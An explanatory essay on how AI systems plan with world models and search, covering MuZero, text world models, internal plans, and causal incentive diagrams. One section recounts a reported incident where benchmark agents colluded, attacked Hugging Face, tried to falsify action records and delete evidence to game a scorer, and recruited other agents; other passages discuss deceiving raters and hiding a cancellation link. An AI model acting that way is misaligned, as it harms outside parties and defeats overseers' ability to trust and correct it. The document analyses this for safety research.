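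Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the correct value for every policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. The values only need to be correct for all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. But the guarantee can fail if even one deterministic policy is left out. If that policy is the only optimal one, the model may give it too low a value, and the planner may choose a worse one.

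Value equivalence lets a model leave out a great deal, which looks less attractive when the score omits something people care about. The planner that drafts replies to a cancelling customer needs a model that predicts who will stay. That model doesn't need to represent the customer's annoyance, or the money they lose on a subscription they don't want, except where these affect whether they leave. An engineer who inspected its predicted states might therefore find no sign of the harm. This makes it harder to use a world model as a safeguard by reading its predictions.

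MuZero is still a state planner by the definition used so far, because it predicts rewards and values for the game after a given series of moves, even if nobody can draw the positions in between.

### Plans that depart from habit

Grimm and colleagues also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the error in value equivalence. The data, however, come only from policies that MuZero has followed. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how good its model is for other behaviour. They trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 copies on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they measured the gap between the reward it would really earn and the reward that the model predicted:

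$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|.$$

For MuZero's own behaviour, the gap was close to zero over short horizons and grew with each further step, even within the five or ten steps that training covers. Jinke He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole problem, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely MuZero was to take it. In all three environments, the model was less accurate about less likely sequences.

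They also used models from early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same program learned later. The errors were large in the pole and spacecraft problems. This limits search, because even a deeper search will not find a better strategy if the model does not rate it as better.

The final experiment removed the prior, so the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the learned value function with random play inside the model. Search without the prior worked to some degree on the pole problem, though much worse than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely on the spacecraft problem and Breakout. With the prior restored, planning did better than the policy alone on the pole and spacecraft problems, but not in Breakout.

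He et al. conclude that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is accurate. They checked this directly on the pole problem and found smaller prediction errors along the paths the prior had guided.

The test was severe, since MuZero normally plans with both the prior and the value function. With both, planning beat the policy alone throughout training. The environments were also small and deterministic. The result doesn't apply to AlphaZero, whose simulator is as accurate for unusual moves as for ordinary ones, and it may not apply to models that learn to predict whole observations.

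Even so, it bears on the common fear that planners will find a route to a high score that nobody thought of. To find one, a planner needs a world model that correctly predicts behaviour unlike anything in its training data. If the company had never hidden a cancellation link, a model fitted only to the company's records would have little basis for predicting what would happen if it did. (A model can also be wrong in a plan's favour, and a planner may then choose the plan because of the error.) A model with broad knowledge of how people behave could make the prediction without records of hidden links, which is partly why language models are interesting as world models.

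### One beam search, two kinds of score

MuZero and a chatbot's text searches come from different traditions, but the same algorithm can serve both. In 2021 Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine built the Trajectory Transformer, a network of the same type as a language model. Its input and output are records of behaviour instead of words. Each record is a long sequence of tokens that represent a simulated robot's state, its action, the reward, the next state and so on. Given the beginning of a record, the network can continue it.

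The researchers used beam search to choose among continuations, and they could change what the robot did by changing the score. Ranking by probability, as in beam search over text, gives the most typical continuation, so the robot imitates whoever produced the records. Ranking by predicted reward, with

$$\sum_t \hat{r}_t + \hat{R},$$

gives the continuation that pays best. Here $\hat{r}_t$ is the reward that the network predicts at step $t$, and $\hat{R}$ is its estimate of what will come after the last step. The robot is now planning.

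Suppose the records come from a driver who moved the cart with (0, 1, 1) on seven days out of ten and with (1, 0, 0) on two. Ranking by probability returns (0, 1, 1), and ranking by reward, including the penalty for effort, returns (1, 0, 0). The network outputs predicted positions in both cases. So a system that contains a world model and runs a search is not a state planner if its score does not depend on how desirable the predicted states are.

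Janner, Li and Levine's planner still drew candidate steps from those to which the network assigned high probability, then ranked them by reward. Like MuZero's prior, this keeps the search close to the behaviour in the data.

The researchers also used the same network in a way that is harder to classify. They put a desired final state at the front of the record and had the network generate a probable continuation. The score is still probability, as in imitation, but the robot heads for the chosen state. The state at the front of the record directs the robot, as the score does in ordinary planning. Language models get their goals from prompts in much the same way.

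### World models made of text

A rule that appends tokens to a draft cannot predict a customer's reply, but a language model can try. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey systems that use one in this way. They define a text world model as a function

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(s_t, a_t)$$

that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. The state might be a web page, the output of a computer terminal or a conversation with a user.

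Planning over predicted states began partly with RAP, which Hao and colleagues published in 2023. In RAP, the same language model proposes actions and predicts their results, and Monte Carlo tree search chooses which sequences of actions to explore. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the model might propose moving the red block onto the blue one and then describe where all the blocks would be. Li and colleagues report that RAP with a 33-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4 at this puzzle when GPT-4 reasoned step by step without search. RAP scores each step by combining the probability of the action, the model's confidence in the predicted state and the model's own evaluation of the step. The score therefore depends on both the text and the predicted arrangement of blocks.

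WebDreamer, by Gu and colleagues, applied the idea to websites. An agent considers several possible clicks, and GPT-4o describes in ordinary language the page each would open. The agent then makes the click whose predicted page scores best. This is state planning with a horizon of about one step, and longer horizons gave worse results.

Other systems have the language model write a simulator, which then makes the predictions. Lehrach and colleagues had a language model translate the rules of games into Python, then used the code for Monte Carlo tree search. Their system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at most of the games they tried. If the rules are fixed and the translation is correct, such a program avoids much of MuZero's trouble with unfamiliar moves. It can't predict how a customer will behave, because nobody can write that behaviour down as rules.

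How well language models predict the next state depends on the environment and on their training. Li and colleagues report that models trained on recorded interactions predict single steps with about 99% accuracy in text games about household tasks and science experiments, but with markedly lower accuracy in open-ended settings such as web shopping. Models that rely on a prompt alone can identify the right next state more than 75% of the time, but they rarely exceed 65% when they have to put a whole procedure in order.

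Accuracy is also hard to define here. A predicted shopping page may match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for, while a loosely worded prediction that includes the product would lead the agent to the right click. Huang and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, therefore train a world model to predict pages that make a fixed agent as likely to take the recorded next action as the real page would. This resembles value equivalence and has the same weakness, because the model can omit whatever doesn't affect that agent's decisions.

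Researchers often simulate users by asking an ordinary chatbot to play one, but these simulated users tend to be too polite and forgiving. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants and found that many of the simulators made the agents' tasks too easy. In the cancellation example, a simulated customer who never gets angry about a missing link would make hiding the link look even better to the planner than it is.

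Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, studied how far ahead an agent should look. Their agent first chooses a number of steps, which can be zero. It then simulates that many steps with a world model, reflects on what went wrong in the simulation, and picks a real action. In one version the agent's weights are fixed, and in another it learns through reinforcement learning when looking ahead is worthwhile.

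With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent, the untrained version completed 41% of the household tasks in a benchmark called ALFWorld, and the trained version completed 89%. RAP completed 29%, and ReAct, a common method that alternates reasoning with action and uses no world model, completed 19%. On a shopping benchmark, RAP did worse than ReAct with all three language models that Liu and colleagues tried. They don't explain that result, but RAP uses the same general model to propose actions and predict their results, while they trained their own world model on interactions with the benchmark environments. This training seems to matter a lot. The untrained agent did worse with DeepSeek-V3.2 as its world model, which is much larger but had no such training, than with the smaller trained world models.

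Facts in the imagined states became less accurate with every step, and success in ALFWorld was highest at three steps. This matches the pattern He and colleagues found in MuZero, a very different kind of model.

Imagine-then-Plan uses a world model to consider consequences, but it normally follows only one imagined future, so it isn't a search in the sense of comparing candidates by a score. An agent can revise a harmful plan because of what it foresees, or turn a harmless plan into a harmful one, without producing a list of alternatives for an engineer to inspect.

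The largest effort so far to build a general text world model comes from the Qwen Team at Alibaba. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two models that simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, Android phones and software projects. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions. If an agent taps "Buy Now" on a product page, the model writes the code for the checkout screen that should follow. If the agent runs a program that needs too much memory, the model has to predict the crash from the sizes of the arrays and write the error message.

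On the team's own benchmark, where a language model grades predictions against what really happened, the larger model scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Such a small lead on a test the team built itself is weak evidence that its model is better. The comparison with the same Qwen model before its world-model training, which scored 54.7, is more informative. Search engines were the hardest to simulate, and no model scored above 38 on them.

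The team uses *Qwen-AgentWorld* mainly to train other agents, which practise in the simulated environment and have their weights updated according to how well they do. In one experiment, agents that practised with a simulated search engine, which the team could make deliberately awkward, scored 50.3% on a search benchmark, compared with 45.6% for agents that practised with a real one. The predicted states shape an agent's behaviour during training, as they shape MuZero's priors, but the trained agent does not plan over them when it chooses an action. Whether a system contains a world model, whether its training used one and whether it plans with one are therefore separate questions.

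### Trying an action or simulating it

An agent on a website can also compare clicks by trying them. Alignment researchers call this search in the territory, where the candidates are things in the world, as opposed to search in the map, where they are entries in a model. Both searches can compare candidates in the same way. Someone looking for the shortest route to work can time a walk along each route or measure the routes on a street map, keeping the best so far in either case.

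Suppose a shopping agent has to find the cheapest way to get a parcel delivered, and the page offers three buttons: "Delivery options", "Apply voucher" and "Buy now". An agent that searches on the live site presses each button, reads the result and goes back, but going back doesn't undo a purchase. An agent that searches over predicted states uses its world model to predict what each button would do, and rejects "Buy now" without touching the site because it predicts that the button would place an order. But it may also predict that the voucher will work when the shop has already withdrawn it, a mistake it would discover by pressing "Apply voucher".

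Building a model that predicts how a website responds takes effort, but an agent can then reuse the model for many tasks its builders didn't have in mind. Li and colleagues describe a web model that learned from more than a million recorded visits to real sites. Searching on the real site needs no such preparation and involves no prediction errors, but the agent must take a real action to test each candidate.

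An agent that simulates a thousand clicks on a website affects the real site only when it makes the click it has chosen. If it tries those thousand clicks on the real site instead, each one takes effect, and some may do damage before the search has chosen anything. More search therefore carries a direct risk when the agent tries its options in the real environment, whatever the score measures. AlphaEvolve's search for a matrix procedure ran its candidates for real, which is fairly safe as long as the environment is a sealed computer, while its search for a data-centre scheduling rule tested candidates in a simulation.

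Many systems search partly in a model and partly in the real world. Model-predictive control uses a model to choose its next action, takes that action in the real world, and then corrects its estimate of the current state. A simulated search can also include real-world steps, such as when a language model simulating a shop looks up the current price on the real site.

An agent that has access to a world model may not use it to plan. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Qian and colleagues in which some agents that could call on a world model did so in fewer than 1% of episodes.

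## Which kind of search does a language-model agent do?

A language-model agent usually runs in a loop. A program gives a language model a goal and a record of events so far. The model writes some reasoning and an action, and the program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. Each call produces one action, and the program's code contains no list of other candidates to compare it with, no scorer and no world model.

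The model may still be comparing actions. Suppose the company with the cancelling customer replaces its support assistant with an agent of this kind and tells it to keep customers. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action, the agent might write that the customer will probably leave today if the reply opens with the cancellation link, and that she may accept a discount if the reply asks for her reasons first. If the agent then asks for her reasons, it has done state planning with a budget of two, written in English. If another agent sent the same reply with no written reasoning, the comparison might have happened inside the network, during training, or not at all.

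The code can mislead in the other direction too, since an elaborate best-of-N loop may contain no prediction about the customer.

| Where the comparison happens | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|
| The program around the model | Every candidate and its score |
| The chain of thought | The text, which may misdescribe the computation |
| The network, while it runs | Arrays of numbers that need decoding |
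| Training, before anyone uses the model | The training data |

### Search done in advance

A system that compares options while it runs does direct optimisation. It computes the best action afresh for each situation. Amortised optimisation moves the work to training. Engineers collect situations $s_j$ with good actions $a_j$, which may come from an expensive search, and fit a network $f_\theta$ to reproduce them:

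$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_j \ell\big(f_\theta(s_j), a_j\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the network's action is from the good one. In a new situation $s$, the system evaluates $f_{\theta^*}(s)$ and acts on the result.

Direct optimisation takes more computation per decision, improves with more search, and can produce behaviour unlike anything the system did before. An amortised system needs little computation per decision but a lot of data, and its behaviour in new situations depends on how the network generalises. Many systems combine the two. MuZero, for example, does direct tree search guided by an amortised prior, which is trained on the results of earlier searches.

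Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can learn to imitate a strong planner. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, or roughly 8,864 days of computing. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score. The program that runs it never generates the opponent's replies.

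The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the score. But in a tournament between programs it was rated 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish used to train it, a gap at which the stronger player takes about 91% of the points. Direct search also still made a large difference to AlphaZero, whose rating rose from 1992 with its value network alone to 2470 with 400 simulations per move.

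In winning positions, the network would score several moves close to 100%. Because it kept no plan from one turn to the next, it could start a different winning line each turn and never finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to break these ties.

This network is a crude state planner, like the scorer fitted to records of which customers stayed, because it scores each of about 30 candidate moves by its predicted effect on the game. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that name a move directly, without visibly comparing options. Among networks with 9 million parameters, one that named moves directly solved 65.7% of a smaller puzzle set, and one that scored every move solved 83.3%. Most of that difference seems to arise because scoring every move provides more training data.

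An amortised system can also reproduce the effects of a planner's aims without planning. If engineers trained a network on replies from the planner that hides the cancellation link, the network would hide links too, possibly without predicting anything about customers.

### A search tree written as text

A model can also run a whole search within one answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares this with search run by an outside program. The Google DeepMind team trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters only on text records of chess and three other board games. Given a position and a move, the transformer writes out the next position, the legal moves and a chance of winning for each, so it serves as both world model and scorer.

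For external planning, a program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at each step. The model's estimated chess rating was 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, 3157 with 1,000 and 3209 with 2,000.

In the researchers' internal planning method, the model does the search itself, without an outside program. They turned search trees into text, with positions, moves and values in order, and trained the model to write such a tree before its final move. It wrote a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 test positions, and it played better when the prompt asked for a larger tree. In one position, the model's first estimate favoured the wrong move, but it found the only winning move after writing out its three best lines one step further.

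A program that calls this model receives one long answer containing candidate moves, predicted states and scores. This is state planning because the predicted states are positions in a chess game, whereas in the tree search over reasoning steps described earlier, a model only predicts more of its own text.

Schultz and colleagues deliberately trained their model to search, using search trees that a chess engine had annotated. They say that designing good value functions for general conversation, where no engine can supply the values, remains an open question. Much of the training of general-purpose reasoning models rewards correct answers and completed tasks. If listing options and predicting their results earns more reward, training will reinforce that format even though nobody chose it.

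Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what a network computes. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A written search tree is better evidence than that explanation, because Schultz and colleagues found that larger trees gave stronger play. But a longer text also gives the network more computation, so the improvement may not come entirely from the tree's content.

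### Plans inside a network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports finding plans in a network whose designers had given it no world model. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning on 250 million moves. It performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

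They count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions. They looked for evidence of each of the three.

To find plans, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. One probe used the 32 numbers that a layer keeps for a single square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another did the same for the agent's own path. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network holds information about the agent's future moves that is hard to read off the position.

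The researchers decoded these plans after each round of computation and saw routes extend forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it moved, its decoded plans became better predictions of its later actions.

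Finally, they edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They then altered the network's numbers to represent "never" on the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% after random edits of the same size. It pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% after random edits.

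The network learned all this because planning helped it solve levels. This doesn't show that every capable network learns to plan, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Language models plan ahead in at least one setting, writing verse. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, possibly because their tools missed the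 rest.

Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In all three, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, more easily in larger models. They then replaced that activity to see which models depended on it, and only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 did. A probe can therefore find a plan that the network doesn't use, at least at that position, so the edits to the Sokoban agent are stronger evidence than the decoded arrows.

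A planned rhyme is also a plan about text, because the model picks a word and writes towards it without taking the reader's reaction into account. The result shows that a language model can work back from a goal several words away, but choosing an ending for a line is closer to output search than to state planning.

### What a general agent has to know

The behaviour of a competent agent can also reveal what it has learned about its environment, without anyone opening the network. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents and environments that meet these conditions:

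- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and some series of actions leads from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances.
- The agent accepts many goals, such as reaching a given state, and can take them in sequence or as an either-or choice. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence.
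- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. For $n$ above 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent has to commit to one of two goals: the door opens on more than 30 of the next 100 pulls, or on 30 or fewer. A competent agent commits to the likelier goal, so its choice shows roughly which side of 30% the true probability is on. Repeating the choice with other thresholds narrows down the probability.

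An agent can be fairly poor and still give a good estimate. If it succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 steps, and the true probability is 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If the true probability is 0.01, the same agent's estimate may be off by 0.02, so a competent agent may know little about unlikely disasters.

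Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for an agent that only pursues goals it must achieve with its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. The researchers tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that failed completely at some goals and so broke the last condition. The average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

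A general agent therefore needs a more complete model than a value-equivalent one like MuZero's. Its model can't leave out the flickering lamp beside the cart's track, because the agent's next instruction might be to switch the lamp off.

Language-model agents don't meet the conditions. The internet is not a small environment with fixed rules, and nobody has shown that such an agent comes within a known factor of the best possible performance on every goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes one obstacle by extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But as Richens and colleagues stress, the theorem proves only that an agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. This limit matters more for the question of risk. If something like the theorem holds for language-model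 agents, every sufficiently general one will contain a world model, so overseers couldn't use its presence to distinguish dangerous agents from harmless ones. They would need to know whether an agent's choices depend on its predictions.

### Swapping the consequence

A simple test for this is to hold the candidate texts fixed, change what the agent expects them to cause, and see whether its choice changes. Let $p(c \mid o)$ be the probability that the agent picks candidate $c$ when it expects the outcomes $o$ from the candidates, and let $o'$ be a different set of outcomes for the same texts. If only the texts matter, then

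$$p(c \mid o) = p(c \mid o')$$

for every candidate. If the consequences matter, the probability moves towards candidates whose expected outcomes have improved.

In the cancellation example, the state planner sends the third reply, which hides the link, because it has the highest predicted chance of keeping the customer, 0.80. Suppose the agent then learns that this customer leaves at once when a company hides things from her, but tends to stay when it is open. The predicted chance for the second reply, which shows the link, rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and the chance for the third falls to 0.65, so the planner switches to the second. An output search that scores only the writing sends the first reply in both cases.

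Researchers can introduce the new fact in three places, and each tests something slightly different. They can put it in the prompt, which tests the whole agent. They can edit a prediction in the chain of thought, and if the agent's choice stays the same, the written prediction was probably not guiding it. Or they can edit the network's internal numbers. A change to the prompt also needs a control, because a model may react to any new sentence. The control could be an equally long fact about the customer that has no bearing on whether she stays.

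The swap tests what a choice depends on, but it can't show whether the network ran a search. An amortised network trained on many customers of both types could have learned to switch replies without searching. Unfamiliar consequences make this less likely, just as the overloaded cart distinguished a planner from an imitator of the driver. A failure is also ambiguous, because an agent can predict correctly and then choose badly. Richens and colleagues similarly warn that researchers often infer that a network has a world model because it adapts sensibly when they edit its representation of the world, but expecting it to adapt sensibly already assumes something close to a world model.

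The Sokoban edits are close to this test, but marking a route as "never" changes the plan itself. A true swap would leave the planned route alone and make the network predict that a box will get stuck at the end of it. Bush and colleagues do give individual examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or vanish partway through a level, so that the same moves have different results. They don't give a success rate for these cases.

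An experiment on factual recall suggests that a more exact swap is possible in language models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first represents Texas and then answers Austin. The Anthropic researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, and the model answered Sacramento. If researchers could find the representation of "the customer will leave" in a support agent, they could try replacing it the same way.

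### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

The best-documented case of agents pursuing a goal through real systems dates from July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI calls highly persistent. As far as is publicly known, the program around the models contained no explicit state planner.

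METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines what the agents wrote as they worked. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

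Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. According to METR, their shared aim was to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours they could work out the correct flag for any task, but they held back from doing so because they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to make the record look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

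This is close to a natural version of the swap test. An output search that scored only whether the flag was correct would have submitted it. The agents had the correct flag but rejected it because of what they predicted would happen if they submitted it. Their prediction was wrong. METR's understanding is that OpenAI never implemented the check, so the flag would have been accepted and the agents did not need clues about the scorer. The error in the agents' model led to more harm here, although Demski's point that a planner can do only as well as its model allows usually sounds like a limit on danger.

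The agents' private reasoning also contains explicit predictions. One considered planting a false record and wrote, "If evaluator later collects it, scorer may prioritize it!" Another wanted to delete evidence, although it doubted this would work: "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." Agents that recruited others for risky experiments also argued from consequences. They looked for agents that had little budget left or already expected to fail, and told them that they had nothing to lose and that hundreds of others would benefit.

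Some of the behaviour looks less like planning. METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and partly from a general inclination to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the shared message board, more than 90% soon took part, which could reflect a habit of following a group as much as each agent's own calculation. At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

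The studied agents' written reasoning calls for caution. The investigators relied on other AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to analyse most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They also couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't change what an agent believed about the scorer and watch it choose again. However, the studied agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their chains of thought, which they seemed to think the scorer wouldn't read. This makes it less likely that they wrote the reasoning for show.

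### Engines that search far more

Chess and Go programs compare more options than a person or a language model could write down. According to Schultz and colleagues, AlphaZero runs about 10,000 simulations per move and traditional chess engines run up to millions. Chess engines have been stronger than the best humans for decades, yet no comparable incident involving a chess or Go engine is widely known. If comparing many options were enough to make a system steer the world in unwanted ways, these programs should have been among the first to do so.

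But these engines are also among the purest state planners that exist, so their record counts against the idea that state planning is dangerous in itself as much as against the idea that a large search is dangerous. The states they predict are only board positions, so an engine that predicts it will lose can't consider cutting off its opponent's electricity. Ruoss and colleagues similarly set aside concerns about society for "closed domains, such as chess".

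The agents at OpenAI differed from chess engines in several other ways that could explain what happened, which weakens the comparison.

An engine returns a move, which a person or a program plays on a board, while the OpenAI agents could run commands on networked computers. With that access to tools, even a search over output sequences could do damage if a program executed the highest-scoring text.

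A language model has learned from a wide range of human writing, so it can represent companies, servers and automated scorers. An engine with the same tools couldn't use them because it lacks this knowledge. Knowledge is hard to separate from state planning, since a planner can only predict what its model covers.

Training on outcomes can't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because AlphaZero also learned from winning and losing. But the rules of chess decide who has won, and no move can change them. Agents that learn from automated scorers on real computers may sometimes earn reward by fooling the scorer. METR did not investigate how training produced the agents' behaviour.

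The amount of search is also uncertain. An engine evaluates a million positions with a small, fast evaluator, while a language model may use far more computation to write a single paragraph about two options. The agents may have performed more arithmetic operations per decision than the engines.

An experiment could remove most of these differences by using one model, one set of tools and one impossible task. Existing experiments on reasoning length vary how long a model thinks. Researchers could instead vary the consequences that agents predict, by telling half of them that the scorer checks only the flag and the other half that it also reads the record of their actions. If only the second group looked for information about the scorer, the predicted consequences would be the cause.

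## When does a search create an incentive to influence the world?

A system can predict an effect without having anything to gain from it. For example, a support assistant might predict that its reply will annoy a customer, even though the annoyance doesn't affect the reply's score. Causal influence diagrams, which show the causal links between a system's decision and its score, help to separate such cases from those where influencing the world would improve the score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact rule for reading incentives from these diagrams.

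### Paths from the decision to the score

A causal influence diagram has a node for the decision, a node for the score (called the utility), and nodes for whatever else matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Arrows into the decision show what information the system has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves the utility.

Suppose a website chooses which posts to show a user and scores itself by clicks. The posts change the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both:

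$$\text{posts} \to \text{opinions} \to \text{clicks}, \qquad \text{posts} \to \text{clicks}.$$

The website has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its choice of posts affects the clicks through them. Everitt and colleagues define this with a counterfactual. Let the system make its best decision, but give one variable $X$ the value it would have had under some other decision $d$. If the expected score changes, there is an incentive on $X$:

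$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid z].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a policy with the highest expected score, $z$ is what the system knows when it decides, $U$ is the score, and $U_{X_d}$ is the score if only $X$ responds to the other decision. The inequality must hold for every $\pi^*$.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, so we can check for the incentive by looking at the diagram. The website's diagram has such a path through the user's opinions. They suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the website could get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong feelings.

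In the theorem, "admits" means that a path allows an incentive for some set of numbers, though the real numbers may not produce one. For example, the website has nothing to gain by trying to change a particular user's mind if nothing it shows can do so. The theorem is stronger when there is no path, because then no set of numbers can produce an incentive.

The path also has to begin at the decision. The opinions the user held before visiting the site affect the clicks too, but no choice of posts can change them. An older definition lacked this requirement and counted every variable that a system would benefit from controlling. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, by that definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring this about.

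### The cancellation email drawn three ways

The assistant that chooses among three replies to a cancelling customer can have at least three different diagrams, depending on what scores the replies.

| What scores the reply | Arrows | What the assistant has an incentive to influence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed text scorer | reply → score; reply → customer's choice | Nothing about the customer |
| A live rater | reply → rater's beliefs → score; reply → customer's choice | The rater's beliefs |
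| The predicted outcome | reply → customer's choice → score | The customer's choice and whatever leads to it |

With the fixed text scorer, the assistant sends the best-written reply, which scores 0.9. If the customer reacted as if they had received the reply that hides the cancellation link, the score would still be 0.9, because no arrow leads from the customer to the score. The reply affects the customer only as a side effect.

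When the assistant scores predicted outcomes, it sends the reply that hides the link, which has a 0.80 chance of keeping the customer. If the customer reacted as if they had received the best-written reply, the expected score would fall to 0.60. Because the two scores differ, the assistant has an incentive to influence the customer's choice. A more detailed diagram would include whether the customer finds the link. This lies on the same path, so the assistant has an incentive to influence it too.

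If a live rater scores each reply before the assistant sends one, the path from reply to rating includes the rater but not the customer. A reply can earn a high rating because it is good or because it misleads the rater into thinking so, perhaps by falsely claiming that the company has already issued a refund. Both routes pass through the rater's beliefs, and the diagram does not distinguish them. If some drafts get higher ratings because they mislead the rater, the search will favour them, even if the assistant has no world model and nothing in the system predicted that they would mislead anyone.

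The theorem doesn't separate output search from state planning, because an output search with a live rater has the worrying path, which runs through a person, while a state planner can lack it, depending on exactly what it predicts.

The planner computes its scores before the customer reads anything, so in a diagram of the physical events, the customer's real choice cannot affect the score. The path through the customer exists inside the planner's world model, where the predicted choice determines the score. A useful diagram for a planner therefore shows the environment as its world model represents it. If the model is accurate, a reply that raises the predicted chance of keeping the customer will also raise the real chance.

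A learned scorer can reflect how past raters responded to influence. If the raters who labelled the training data gave flattering replies high marks, a preference model may have learned to reward flattery. A search that uses such a model will favour flattering replies even when no rater is present and it has no incentive to influence one.

Everitt and colleagues propose a safer design for the website, which would score posts by the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of by real clicks. This stops changes in the user's opinions from affecting the score only if the model predicts what the original user would click. If the model also learned how earlier posts change people, those changes would affect the score again. To prevent this, they suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

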